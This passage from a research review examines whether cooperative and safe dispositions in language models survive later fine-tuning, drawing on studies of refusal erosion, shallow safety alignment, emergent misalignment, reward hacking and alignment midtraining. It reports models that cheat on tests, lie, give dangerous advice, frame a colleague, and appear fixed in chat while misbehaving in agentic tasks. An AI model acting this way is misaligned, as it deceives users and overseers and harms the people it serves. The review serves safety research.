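| OpenAI full-size | GPT-4.1, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | 54%, 23%, 48% | 72%, 34%, 65% |
| Google Flash | Gemini 2.0, 2.5, 3 | 8%, 29%, 57% | 13%, 54%, 84% |
| Google Pro | Gemini 3, 3.1 | 56%, 36% | 78%, 63% |

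OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, but among its full-size models, GPT-5.4 recovered most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while its Pro models became less so. Cooperation did not steadily rise or fall across either company's models, so a business that replaces its agent with the next version cannot assume the new one will cooperate as much.

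Cooperation rates in Anthropic's models varied mainly with model size. The four larger models cooperated 69% to 72% of the time, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time.

Cooperation rates differ across the 25 models partly because of the experiment's design. Most of the smaller models played against each other as well as against fixed strategies such as Tit-for-tat. The larger ones met only fixed strategies, and only once in each game. A conditional cooperator cooperates less often when it meets more defectors. But even after a partner had cooperated, GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less often than Claude Opus 4.6, so the choice of opponents can't explain most of the gap between them.

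### Whether reasoning models cooperate less

Developers also use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some early ones cooperated poorly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to contribute. The game multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally. Players could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another.

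Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and three other conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. OpenAI's reasoning models contributed less, with o1-mini at 5.4 tokens, o1-preview at 9.2, and o3-mini between 9.3 and 12.6. In about 69% of cases, o1-mini contributed a quarter of its tokens or less, which no conventional model ever did.

Reasoning itself may not make models selfish. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set o3-mini to reason more, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The conventional and reasoning models also differed in developer, size and training data, any of which could have affected how much they gave.

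Affonso's data allow closer comparisons with somewhat newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated slightly more than its conventional model V3, 37% of the time compared with 31%.

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, compared three open reasoning models with two instruction-tuned ones in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In single rounds with no information about the partner's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 20%. In games of 30 rounds, the reasoning models cooperated 29 percentage points more with generous opponents than with opponents who tried to extort them, while the instruction-tuned models cooperated about equally with both.

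Jung and colleagues also added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best move in one round may not give the highest total over the game. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, the gap between generous and extortionate opponents grew from 53 points to 80, so it had earlier defected against generous partners partly because it was thinking about one round at a time. The study tested only five models, from different families, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training caused these differences, but it is evidence against a general rule that reasoning models are free-riders.

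### Finding the stage and finding the cause

Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven checkpoints, and the table gives its average cooperation in the six games with a simple choice.

| Latest training stage | Cooperation with 40 rounds visible | Change from 2 to 40 visible rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.5% | −6.4 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −10.6 |
| RLHF | 38.7% | −19.9 |
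| Reinforcement learning on following instructions | 55.9% | −11.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 57.5% | −11.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on programming | 55.5% | −7.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on software repair | 54.3% | −10.4 |

Cooperation was lowest after RLHF and rose by 17 points in the next stage, which rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. Each of the three stages after that changed it by about 2 points or less. Ordinary later training can evidently restore cooperation as well as reduce it. But none of these stages rewarded defection, so the stable rate at the end doesn't show whether cooperation would survive training that did.

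The rise in cooperation may not have been an improvement in every respect, because the model also seemed to respond less to incentives. In the five games where all players have the same role, the instruction-trained model's cooperation fell by less than 1 point as the incentives to cooperate weakened, compared with about 13 points after RLHF. The finished model cooperates as often as the base model did, but its cooperation falls further when it is given a longer record, so the equal rate doesn't mean that the original disposition survived.

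Comparisons like this can show at which training stage cooperation changed, but the type of stage does not explain the change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics hardly affected Nemotron's cooperation, but DeepSeekMath's contributions to public goods fell from 36% to 4% over a stage of the same general kind. DPO coincided with a rise from 54% to 89% in Zephyr and a fall from 38% to 30% in Tülu 3. The model families differ in the data, the reward or preferences, and the amount of training used at each stage.

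The same problem affects explanations of the differences between companies. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's models may behave so consistently because of constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow a set of written principles, but acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the cause. To find it, a researcher would have to repeat one training stage from the same checkpoint and change only one thing. This is feasible for OLMo and Tülu 3, whose developers publish their training data. For example, one could replace the mathematics examples in the supervised stage with an equal amount of ordinary conversation and see whether donations still fell.

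## How further fine-tuning weakens refusals and other safety behaviour

Experiments on refusals can show how a disposition holds up when later training works against it, which comparisons of released models can't. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and researchers have repeatedly fine-tuned such models to see whether they still refuse. Some of these experiments directly trained the behaviour that the earlier training had discouraged. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on deliberately trained cooperation.

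### Refusals after a few harmful examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions absent from the training data, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers with the worst score before and after fine-tuning.

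| Later training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary requests) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary requests) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the tests used different background instructions. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers.

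Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples changed it almost as much as fine-tuning it on a hundred. The test instructions were new, so the model can't simply have memorized harmful answers. It had apparently learned to comply in general. Ten harmless examples that stressed obedience had a similar effect. The closest result for cooperation is that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 400 worked examples removed its reciprocity.

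Fine-tuning on ordinary data did less damage, but it still weakened refusals even though nothing in the data was meant to. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may conflict with refusing. Answers about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning lost more safety than those in other categories, so an average can hide a large loss in one area.

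### Whether newer models resist better

Ordinary data still weakens refusals in somewhat newer models. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on 3,000 random examples from the Dolly dataset. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for LLaMA-3.1-8B. These are increases of 10.6 and 6.6 points, compared with 11.5 points for Llama-2 after fine-tuning on Dolly in a 2023 study. But the two studies used different test questions and amounts of training, so they don't show whether the effect has shrunk.

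The damage depended on which examples the models were trained on. When Bach and colleagues chose the examples that called for the largest changes to the weights, the rates rose to 18.4% and 15.1%. With examples from the middle of the range, they rose only to 5.8% and 4.9%. The most damaging examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, which conflicted with the models' tendency to answer at length. Training a model to reply with only its move in a game creates the same conflict, so some of the change in its wider behaviour could come from the answer format rather than from selfishness.

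Directly rewarding harmful answers remains a very effective way to weaken refusals. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They rewarded harmful answers to requests in a particular disguise and penalized harmful answers to plain requests. In 60 updates, the rate of harmful answers to new requests in that disguise rose from 8% to 82%. The rate for plain requests barely changed.

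No paper in this group repeated the 2023 experiment with harmful examples on a newer model, so there is no clean measure of how the weakness has changed over time. Open models of up to 20 billion parameters clearly still have it, but the largest proprietary models may behave differently. Later fine-tuning is also very common. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 published derivatives of four small open models.

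### Safety training that changes only the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offer an explanation for why so little training can undo refusals. A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

*P*(answer) = *P*(first token) × *P*(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a harmful answer very unlikely just by making the model less likely to start it. Once the model has started, the rest of the answer can be as likely as it was before the training.

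Safety-trained Llama and Gemma models differed from their base models mainly in how they predicted the first few tokens of harmful answers. Base models became much safer when researchers started their answers with the opening words of a refusal. For the Llama base model, harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the opening. When the researchers instead supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama model went on to give a harmful answer in 42% of cases.

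Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changed the first tokens most, and six updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%. The most convincing evidence is an experiment in which Qi and colleagues strongly limited changes to the first five tokens and only weakly limited changes to the rest. After the same kind of training, Llama's rate of harmful answers was 4.6% instead of 89%.

Their account of how this shallowness arises is also plausible. People don't normally write training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it can't learn from the reward how to recover from one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow in this sense.

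The idea doesn't carry over directly to a one-word choice. In Tennant and colleagues' game, the whole answer was a two-token move, so there was no later part for training to leave unchanged. A limit on how much training can change the first few tokens would cover the entire move, so it would protect cooperation but also stop the model from learning anything else about how to play.

A closer parallel arises in games of several rounds, where a model that learned to cooperate by playing with cooperators would rarely have seen a record that included its own defection. One accidental defection could then put it in an unfamiliar situation, where it might keep defecting, much as a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. Tennant and colleagues reduced this risk by starting each episode with a random previous round. One could test a trained cooperator for this weakness by inserting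 a past defection into its record and seeing whether it returns to cooperation.

A model's first words matter less if it reasons before it chooses. The model in *ShallowDefend* writes an assessment of a request and then a decision. Training changed its predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision. Cooperation in a reasoning model may similarly depend on the whole argument that leads to the move, in which case a limit on the first few tokens would protect it poorly.

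A rival explanation is that further training pulls models back towards what they learned in pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, attribute this pull to the far larger amount of pretraining data. Bach and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the examples that damaged refusals most also moved the models closest to their base versions. But moving back towards the base model would not always make a model more selfish, because the base models in Liu and colleagues' comparison differed widely in how often they donated. This pull would therefore erode trained cooperation only in models whose base versions were uncooperative.

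### When one bad habit spreads

Fine-tuning can also produce bad behaviour that was not in the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reports that about 20% of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned, and 65% when the questions were formatted to resemble the coding tasks.

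Betley and colleagues trained two control models, one on secure code for the same tasks and the other on the same flawed code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. Neither became broadly misaligned, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the flawed code mattered. The second control now looks less reassuring, because Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found that 7.1% of answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned a teaching purpose, and almost none otherwise.

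Emergent misalignment also occurs after training on subjects other than code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found it after training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Training on good advice in the same subjects did not cause it. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports rates of misaligned answers between 17% and 35% across several models and subjects. Such answers were again rare after training on good examples.

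Wang and colleagues also looked inside the models for activity patterns that increased after the bad training. One such pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining, and narrow bad examples strengthen one that would behave badly in other ways too. Payoff training might similarly strengthen the character of a ruthless competitor. This would fit Jiao and colleagues' finding that selfishness spread beyond the game, but no one has tested this explanation for cooperation.

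*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harm. A developer who checked only refusals could therefore miss the misalignment, and could also miss a change in cooperation.

Misalignment may spread beyond the narrow task fairly late in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the narrow task before they became misaligned. In GPT-4o, making each update much smaller removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. If training on payoffs works the same way, stopping once an agent bargains well enough could preserve more of its fairness in other settings than training for much longer.

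### How much benign training reverses

Emergent misalignment can be easy to suppress. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. After 35 updates of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

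In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. This is close to the experiment missing for cooperation, because it tests whether a repaired model stays repaired. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved even after the second round of bad advice.

The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, though. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again, suggesting that the apparent immunity came from the difference in length. A similar experiment on cooperation would need selfish and prosocial examples of the same length and format. Otherwise, cooperation could look more durable than it is.

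Retraining a misaligned model on harmless data can also leave some misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a template that looked like code, the rate was ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. GPT-4o without this fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

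Mixing good and bad examples in one round of training left far more misalignment than training on good examples after the bad ones. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost perfectly safe on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when the questions used the template. An agent trained on both fair and exploitative deals is therefore likely to behave differently depending on which kind a new deal resembles.

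### Safe conversation and unsafe actions

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a larger version of this problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests.

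They then gave the model ordinary safety training based on human preferences, with prompts that resembled chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where a model carries out a task by taking actions. Although 70% was the highest result from several tests, it shows that a model can seem repaired in conversation and still act badly.

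Models that learn to cheat differ in how much they misbehave in other ways. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the training with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In one version, all the models learned to cheat. A small Olmo model then misbehaved in 14.8% of cases on average, mostly in a single test where it could frame a colleague, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B became less misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that cheating on coding problems made a model more deceptive but did not produce the broad misalignment that bad advice did.

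These results help show whether prosocial training removes selfishness or only hides it. If it removes selfishness, the model should behave fairly even in situations that resemble its selfish training. Otherwise, it will be fair only in situations like those of its prosocial training. Tennant and colleagues trained their model on the moral reward with the same game and prompts that had taught it to defect. This resembles retraining on secure code after insecure code, which countered the original habit better than retraining on health advice did.

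A company might not have that advantage. Suppose an agent learns to exploit suppliers during automated purchasing, and its developer responds by training it on conversations about fairness. The Anthropic result suggests that the agent might talk about fairness but keep exploiting suppliers. To find out, the developer would have to test it on purchasing tasks like those where it learned to exploit, because a questionnaire or a chat about ethics would probably miss the problem.

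### How well the comparison with cooperation holds

Few everyday requests are harmful, so ordinary fine-tuning rarely gives a model practice in refusing, and its owner may not notice if it stops refusing harmful ones. By contrast, an agent that trades or shares work with others constantly has to choose between cooperation and selfishness. That practice can strengthen or weaken its cooperation, depending on its partners.

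Ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals as a side effect, whereas payoff training against a trusting partner directly rewards defection. The modest loss of refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly is therefore a poor guide to how payoff training would affect cooperation. The experiments that rewarded or demonstrated harmful behaviour are a better guide, but only for cooperation with partners who don't retaliate.

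Khursheed and colleagues first taught gpt-oss-20b a short list of rules, including avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation, through a mixture of documents, examples and reinforcement learning. They then rewarded harmful answers to disguised requests. After 60 updates, the model with the rules gave harmful answers 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the original model. After 120 updates, the two were about equal, so the rule training had delayed the change but not prevented it.

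A model trained without the rule against harm resisted for about as long, so even the delay was not specific to that rule and may have come from the extra training itself.

Other good behaviour held up better. After training that rewarded harmful answers, the model with the rules lied hardly more than before, while the original model lied more. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, the model with the rules still cheated less than the original on written tasks unlike those in training. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that trait training gave similar partial protection.

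The model's reasoning changed too. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model with the rules produced an argument that the rules did not apply, for example because a makeshift blade was only a small weapon. The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. A cooperative model under payoff training might similarly continue to use the language of fairness but generate reasons why a particular partner doesn't deserve fair treatment. Its moves would then be better evidence of its disposition than its explanations.

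The example of an idealized learner in the section on payoff training suggested that a strong disposition resists reinforcement learning better than it resists supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models with and without safety training. Under reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice, the safety-trained version of OpenAI's o3-mini became much less misaligned than the version without safety training. When they fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on examples of bad advice, safety training made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the models became.

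In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) also found that a model's existing habits offer some protection when it learns only from its own answers. They trained 11 models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things. Larger models exploited these users less when acting as a life coach, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. Scores on most standard safety tests did not predict which models would turn harmful. A high cooperation rate before payoff training might also be a poor predictor of how long cooperation lasts.

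Refusal and cooperation also need different measurements. The right response to a seriously harmful request hardly depends on what anyone else does, and a well-trained model refuses almost every time, so if harmful answers rise by ten percentage points, something has clearly gone wrong. Cooperation rates depend on the partner and the prompt as well as the model's weights, so they can fall by ten points with no change to the weights.

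Rare failures also differ in how much harm they do. One harmful answer in 250 could be serious if it helps someone build a weapon, while one defection in 250 rounds would usually do a partner little harm. A residual failure rate as low as the one Dubiński and colleagues found would therefore matter less in most social dilemmas, unless a single move had very high stakes or set off a long run of retaliation.

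## Whether values taught during pretraining last longer

Developers usually add refusals and other safety behaviour after pretraining, and a little further training can weaken them. Some researchers have tried to teach models good behaviour earlier, by adding documents about it to pretraining or to *midtraining*, a shorter stage of training on documents between pretraining and post-training. Two studies from 2026, neither of which measured cooperation, had different results on whether the effect lasts. It survived post-training on about two million conversations in one study, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 examples in the other.

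### Pretraining on stories about well-behaved AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, so they controlled all the training data. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. For one model, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the data, including news articles, research papers and science fiction passages. In each document, an AI in a high-stakes situation considers misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers, and decides against it.

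The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a good and a bad action. The bad action would typically help an AI gain resources or avoid being shut down. Tice and colleagues based the documents on 2,671 of these scenarios and wrote none for the other 1,503. They asked each question in eight formats, with the options in both orders, so that a preference for the first option would not distort the results.

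All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. When the prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the added documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained on the same web text without them. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rates were 7% and 31%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

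Tice and colleagues also varied when the models were trained on the documents. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action in the scenarios that the documents covered, when the prompt described it only as an AI.

| When the model read the documents | Amount | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 41% |
| Throughout pretraining and midtraining | 5.5 billion tokens | 9% | 12% |
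| Only during midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6% | 20% |
| Just after midtraining | 0.5 billion | 1% | 14% |

Documents added late had the largest effect at first, but more of it wore off. The model trained on the documents throughout kept about 80% of its advantage over the model that was never trained on them. The other two models trained on the documents kept 54% and 61%. However, the first model was also trained on 11 times as many documents, so the amount, as well as the timing, could explain the difference. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, at about $35,000 per model.

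However, behaviour learned early doesn't always last. Throughout its training, another model was given documents in which AIs behaved badly. Before post-training, it chose the bad action slightly more often than the ordinary model (51% of the time against 45%). After post-training, and with the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, it chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model (21% against 34%). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to descriptions of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to discourage in post-training.

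Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models mostly kept their level of misalignment and did not return to their pretrained behaviour, but this data did not favour the bad actions. When they instead fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports recommendations, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. By contrast, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on good traits limited the spread of misalignment from bad medical advice. The two experiments used different models and tests, but they give no reason to think that values taught earlier are always better protected.

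### Teaching compassion for animals

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) worked on a much smaller scale. They started with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They trained one copy on about 2,500 documents, such as policy memos and research abstracts, that presented concern for animals as a way to get better results, and another on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary instruction training unrelated to animals.

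The test had 26 questions, such as how a city could relocate foxes living in a park. Another language model marked each answer on criteria including whether it considered the animals' interests and offered ways to reduce harm.

| Unrelated instruction examples so far | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

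The second copy's score rose by 11 points, although the later training had nothing to do with animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this happened because their own questions and answers were structured differently from the public dataset they used afterwards. The test also partly measures how well a model answers questions. Training the base version of Llama on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples raised its score from 10% to between 17% and 20%. The compassionate answers averaged 74 tokens, so the second copy may have learned to answer too briefly to meet many of the criteria, and ordinary training may then have taught it to write more.

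Both copies had been taught compassion, so their final scores don't show that it had gone. A better comparison is with a model trained on documents about urban density, which should have no effect on compassion. After training on 5,000 unrelated examples, a model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the urban-density model 44.8%. Some of the compassion had survived, though the animal-document model's fall from 76.8% suggests that much of it had not.

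The paper states in its list of contributions that the increase in compassion survives later fine-tuning, but it states in its abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 samples. The first claim fits the comparison with the urban-density model, and the second fits the comparison with the copy trained on questions and answers.

The study can't show that documents teach values better than questions and answers do. The copy trained on documents had 5.12 million tokens about compassion, while the copy trained on questions and answers had only 0.19 million, partly because it learned only from the answers. The first copy's large early lead could therefore come from having 27 times as many tokens.

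The kind of later training also mattered. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh followed training on the documents with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model scores the answers. Supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced compassion, but reinforcement learning did not. This makes sense because supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers that rarely mentioned animals. In reinforcement learning, the model learned from its own answers, which the other model scored on general quality, so there was no particular reason for compassion to lower the score.

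### Why the two studies disagree

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the disagreement. Tice and colleagues taught good behaviour to base models and then trained them to follow instructions, while most of the compassion experiments started with a model that already followed instructions. New values might be less durable in such a model. But the order of training can't be the whole explanation, because the experiment that compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning started from the base version of Llama, and supervised fine-tuning still removed much of the compassion.

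The results may also differ because Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained small LoRA matrices, while Tice and colleagues trained all the weights. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* provides some evidence against this explanation. It compared the two methods and found that the trained behaviour survived later harmless training about equally well. How the later training changed the weights seemed to matter more. Continuing to train the same LoRA matrices eroded the behaviour more than merging them into the model and training new ones. Most of these comparisons rest on a single run.

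The amount of data is a more plausible cause. Tice and colleagues' main model was trained on about a thousand times as many tokens about good behaviour as the compassion model was about animals, and even the models that received this data late had about a hundred times as many. Judging by the ratio of value training to later training, however, the compassion model's values should have lasted longer. The late-trained models received 0.5 billion tokens about good behaviour and then about 4 billion in supervised fine-tuning, eight times as much. The compassion model's 5,000 later examples would total only 2.5 million tokens even if each were 500 tokens long, about half as much as its compassion training. If quantity explains the difference, a model probably needs some minimum amount of training on a value for that value to last.

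The tests also differ, and this may be the most important difference. Tice and colleagues had their models choose between two actions, so a model only had to recognize how a well-behaved AI would act. The compassion test required a written answer, in which the model often had to bring up the animals' interests unprompted. Instruction training could easily change what a model mentions without changing which of two actions it chooses.

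OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* supports this explanation because it used several kinds of test on the same models. The researchers trained two copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy was trained on documents about well-behaved AI and the other on documents about badly behaved AI, while a third copy skipped this stage. All three then learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and similar questions, with no safety training.

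On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on text about good behaviour still did best and the copy trained on text about bad behaviour did worst, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In realistic conversations, these two copies scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models had to carry out tasks, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. The gap between 9% and 34% in Tice and colleagues' study may therefore show that a preference between two written options lasted, but not that the model would act on it.

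### Documents followed by examples

Documents may be more useful for preparing a model for later examples of the same behaviour. In research Anthropic published in 2026, models trained first on 41 million tokens about the principles they should follow, and then on examples of good behaviour, misbehaved less than models trained only on the examples. This was true with both 1,250 and 80,000 examples. The examples taught the same values as the documents, so this does not show that the values last through unrelated training.

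*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* tested that next step with two models from this research, both versions of Qwen3-32B. The examples had made both less likely to harm people or leak their own data in simulated tasks. Further training on ordinary instructions then eroded the improvement. At the worst point, the model trained only on examples had lost 88% of it, while the model trained on the documents first had lost 39%. This result is encouraging because the test measured actions, but it comes from one run, and the model trained on the documents had also received more training on the values in total.

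### A fairness charter against profit

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the question of cooperation. Its models worked as dispatchers in an invented world, assigning trading runs to competing crews. Some models were trained on documents about dispatchers who followed an egalitarian charter. The charter gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year, and it never mentions price. Other models were trained on documents about dispatchers who maximized profit by choosing the cheapest crew.

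The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents. After ordinary instruction training, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. They then tested it on assignments where the two conflicted. The model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, even though the fairer crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest.

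When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, this rate fell to 13%. Only those examples, 2% of the data, showed which motive to prefer, because in the rest either motive led to the right answer. Using 164 examples that favoured the charter had a weaker effect on the model that had read about profit, which then chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

Baines and colleagues trained all the weights of a base model during midtraining, so the loss can't be due to small LoRA matrices or to starting with a model that already followed instructions. The model now favoured profit, but in conversation it described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

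The charter's values survived reinforcement learning no better than supervised fine-tuning here, even when the charter and profit agreed on every training assignment. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised the rate of fair choices by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning but only 8 points after reinforcement learning. Finding the lowest price is simpler than applying the charter's rules, so a model rewarded only for the right answer may learn to choose by price. When the model could reason first, it often considered ideas from the charter, and sometimes quoted it, but still chose the cheapest crew. The compassion study's result with AI feedback therefore does not apply to all reinforcement learning.

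### What documents about cooperation might do

No one appears to have put documents about cooperation into pretraining or midtraining and then tested the model in social dilemmas. Liu and colleagues compared cooperation in base models and later versions, but did not change the base models' training data. Baines and colleagues' task is not a social dilemma, because the dispatcher has no payoff of its own and the crews can't respond to its choices.

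Still, their result suggests that a few selfish examples could override cooperation learned from documents. GPT-4o fits this pattern, since 400 selfish examples removed its inherited reciprocity. A retailer could cause a similar change by fine-tuning a purchasing agent on its past deals. If the fair offer was also the cheapest in most of those deals, the few in which it wasn't would determine what the agent learned.

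Documents might help more in situations that later training doesn't cover. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, earlier training on documents about the charter raised its compliance with the other two from 19% to 53%. A model trained on many documents about fair dealing might similarly cooperate in new kinds of negotiation, though not reliably.

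The result would also depend on the test. A Prisoner's Dilemma with two labelled moves resembles Tice and colleagues' two-option questions, so documents about cooperation might have a lasting effect on play in that game but little effect on open-ended bargaining. An experimenter should use both tests, before and after payoff training, on three groups of models: one trained on documents about cooperation, one on documents about betrayal and one on documents about something unrelated. If the betrayal group cooperated as much as the cooperation group, the cause would be familiarity with the subject rather than the values in the documents.

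## Formal models of how much later training reverses a disposition

Developers could try to make cooperation last by training for it longer. Few experiments show how much this would help, because most trained the first disposition for one fixed length of time. Two formal theories address the question and disagree. In the counting model of Brennan and colleagues, ten times as much earlier training takes ten times as much later training to reverse. Ji and colleagues argue that the more deeply developers align a model, the faster it returns to its pretrained behaviour. Neither theory is about cooperation in particular, but both could apply to it.

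### A learner that counts rewards

The counting learner chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule, for example between sending a confidential document and withholding it, according to how often each has earned a reward in that situation. After *h* exposures that rewarded conduct and *n* that rewarded only the task, it takes the task action with probability

*p* = (*a* + *n*) / (*a* + *b* + *h* + *n*)

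The constants *a* and *b* are starting counts for the task and for conduct, representing the learner's leaning before any experience. To apply the formula to cooperation, one can treat defection as the task action, prosocial training as the *h* exposures and payoff training as the *n* exposures. The table shows the effect of payoff training when *a* = *b* = 1 and *h* = 100.

| Payoff exposures (*n*) | Calculation | Probability of defecting |
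|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/102 | 0.0098 |
| 10 | 11/112 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 51/152 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 101/202 | 0.50 |
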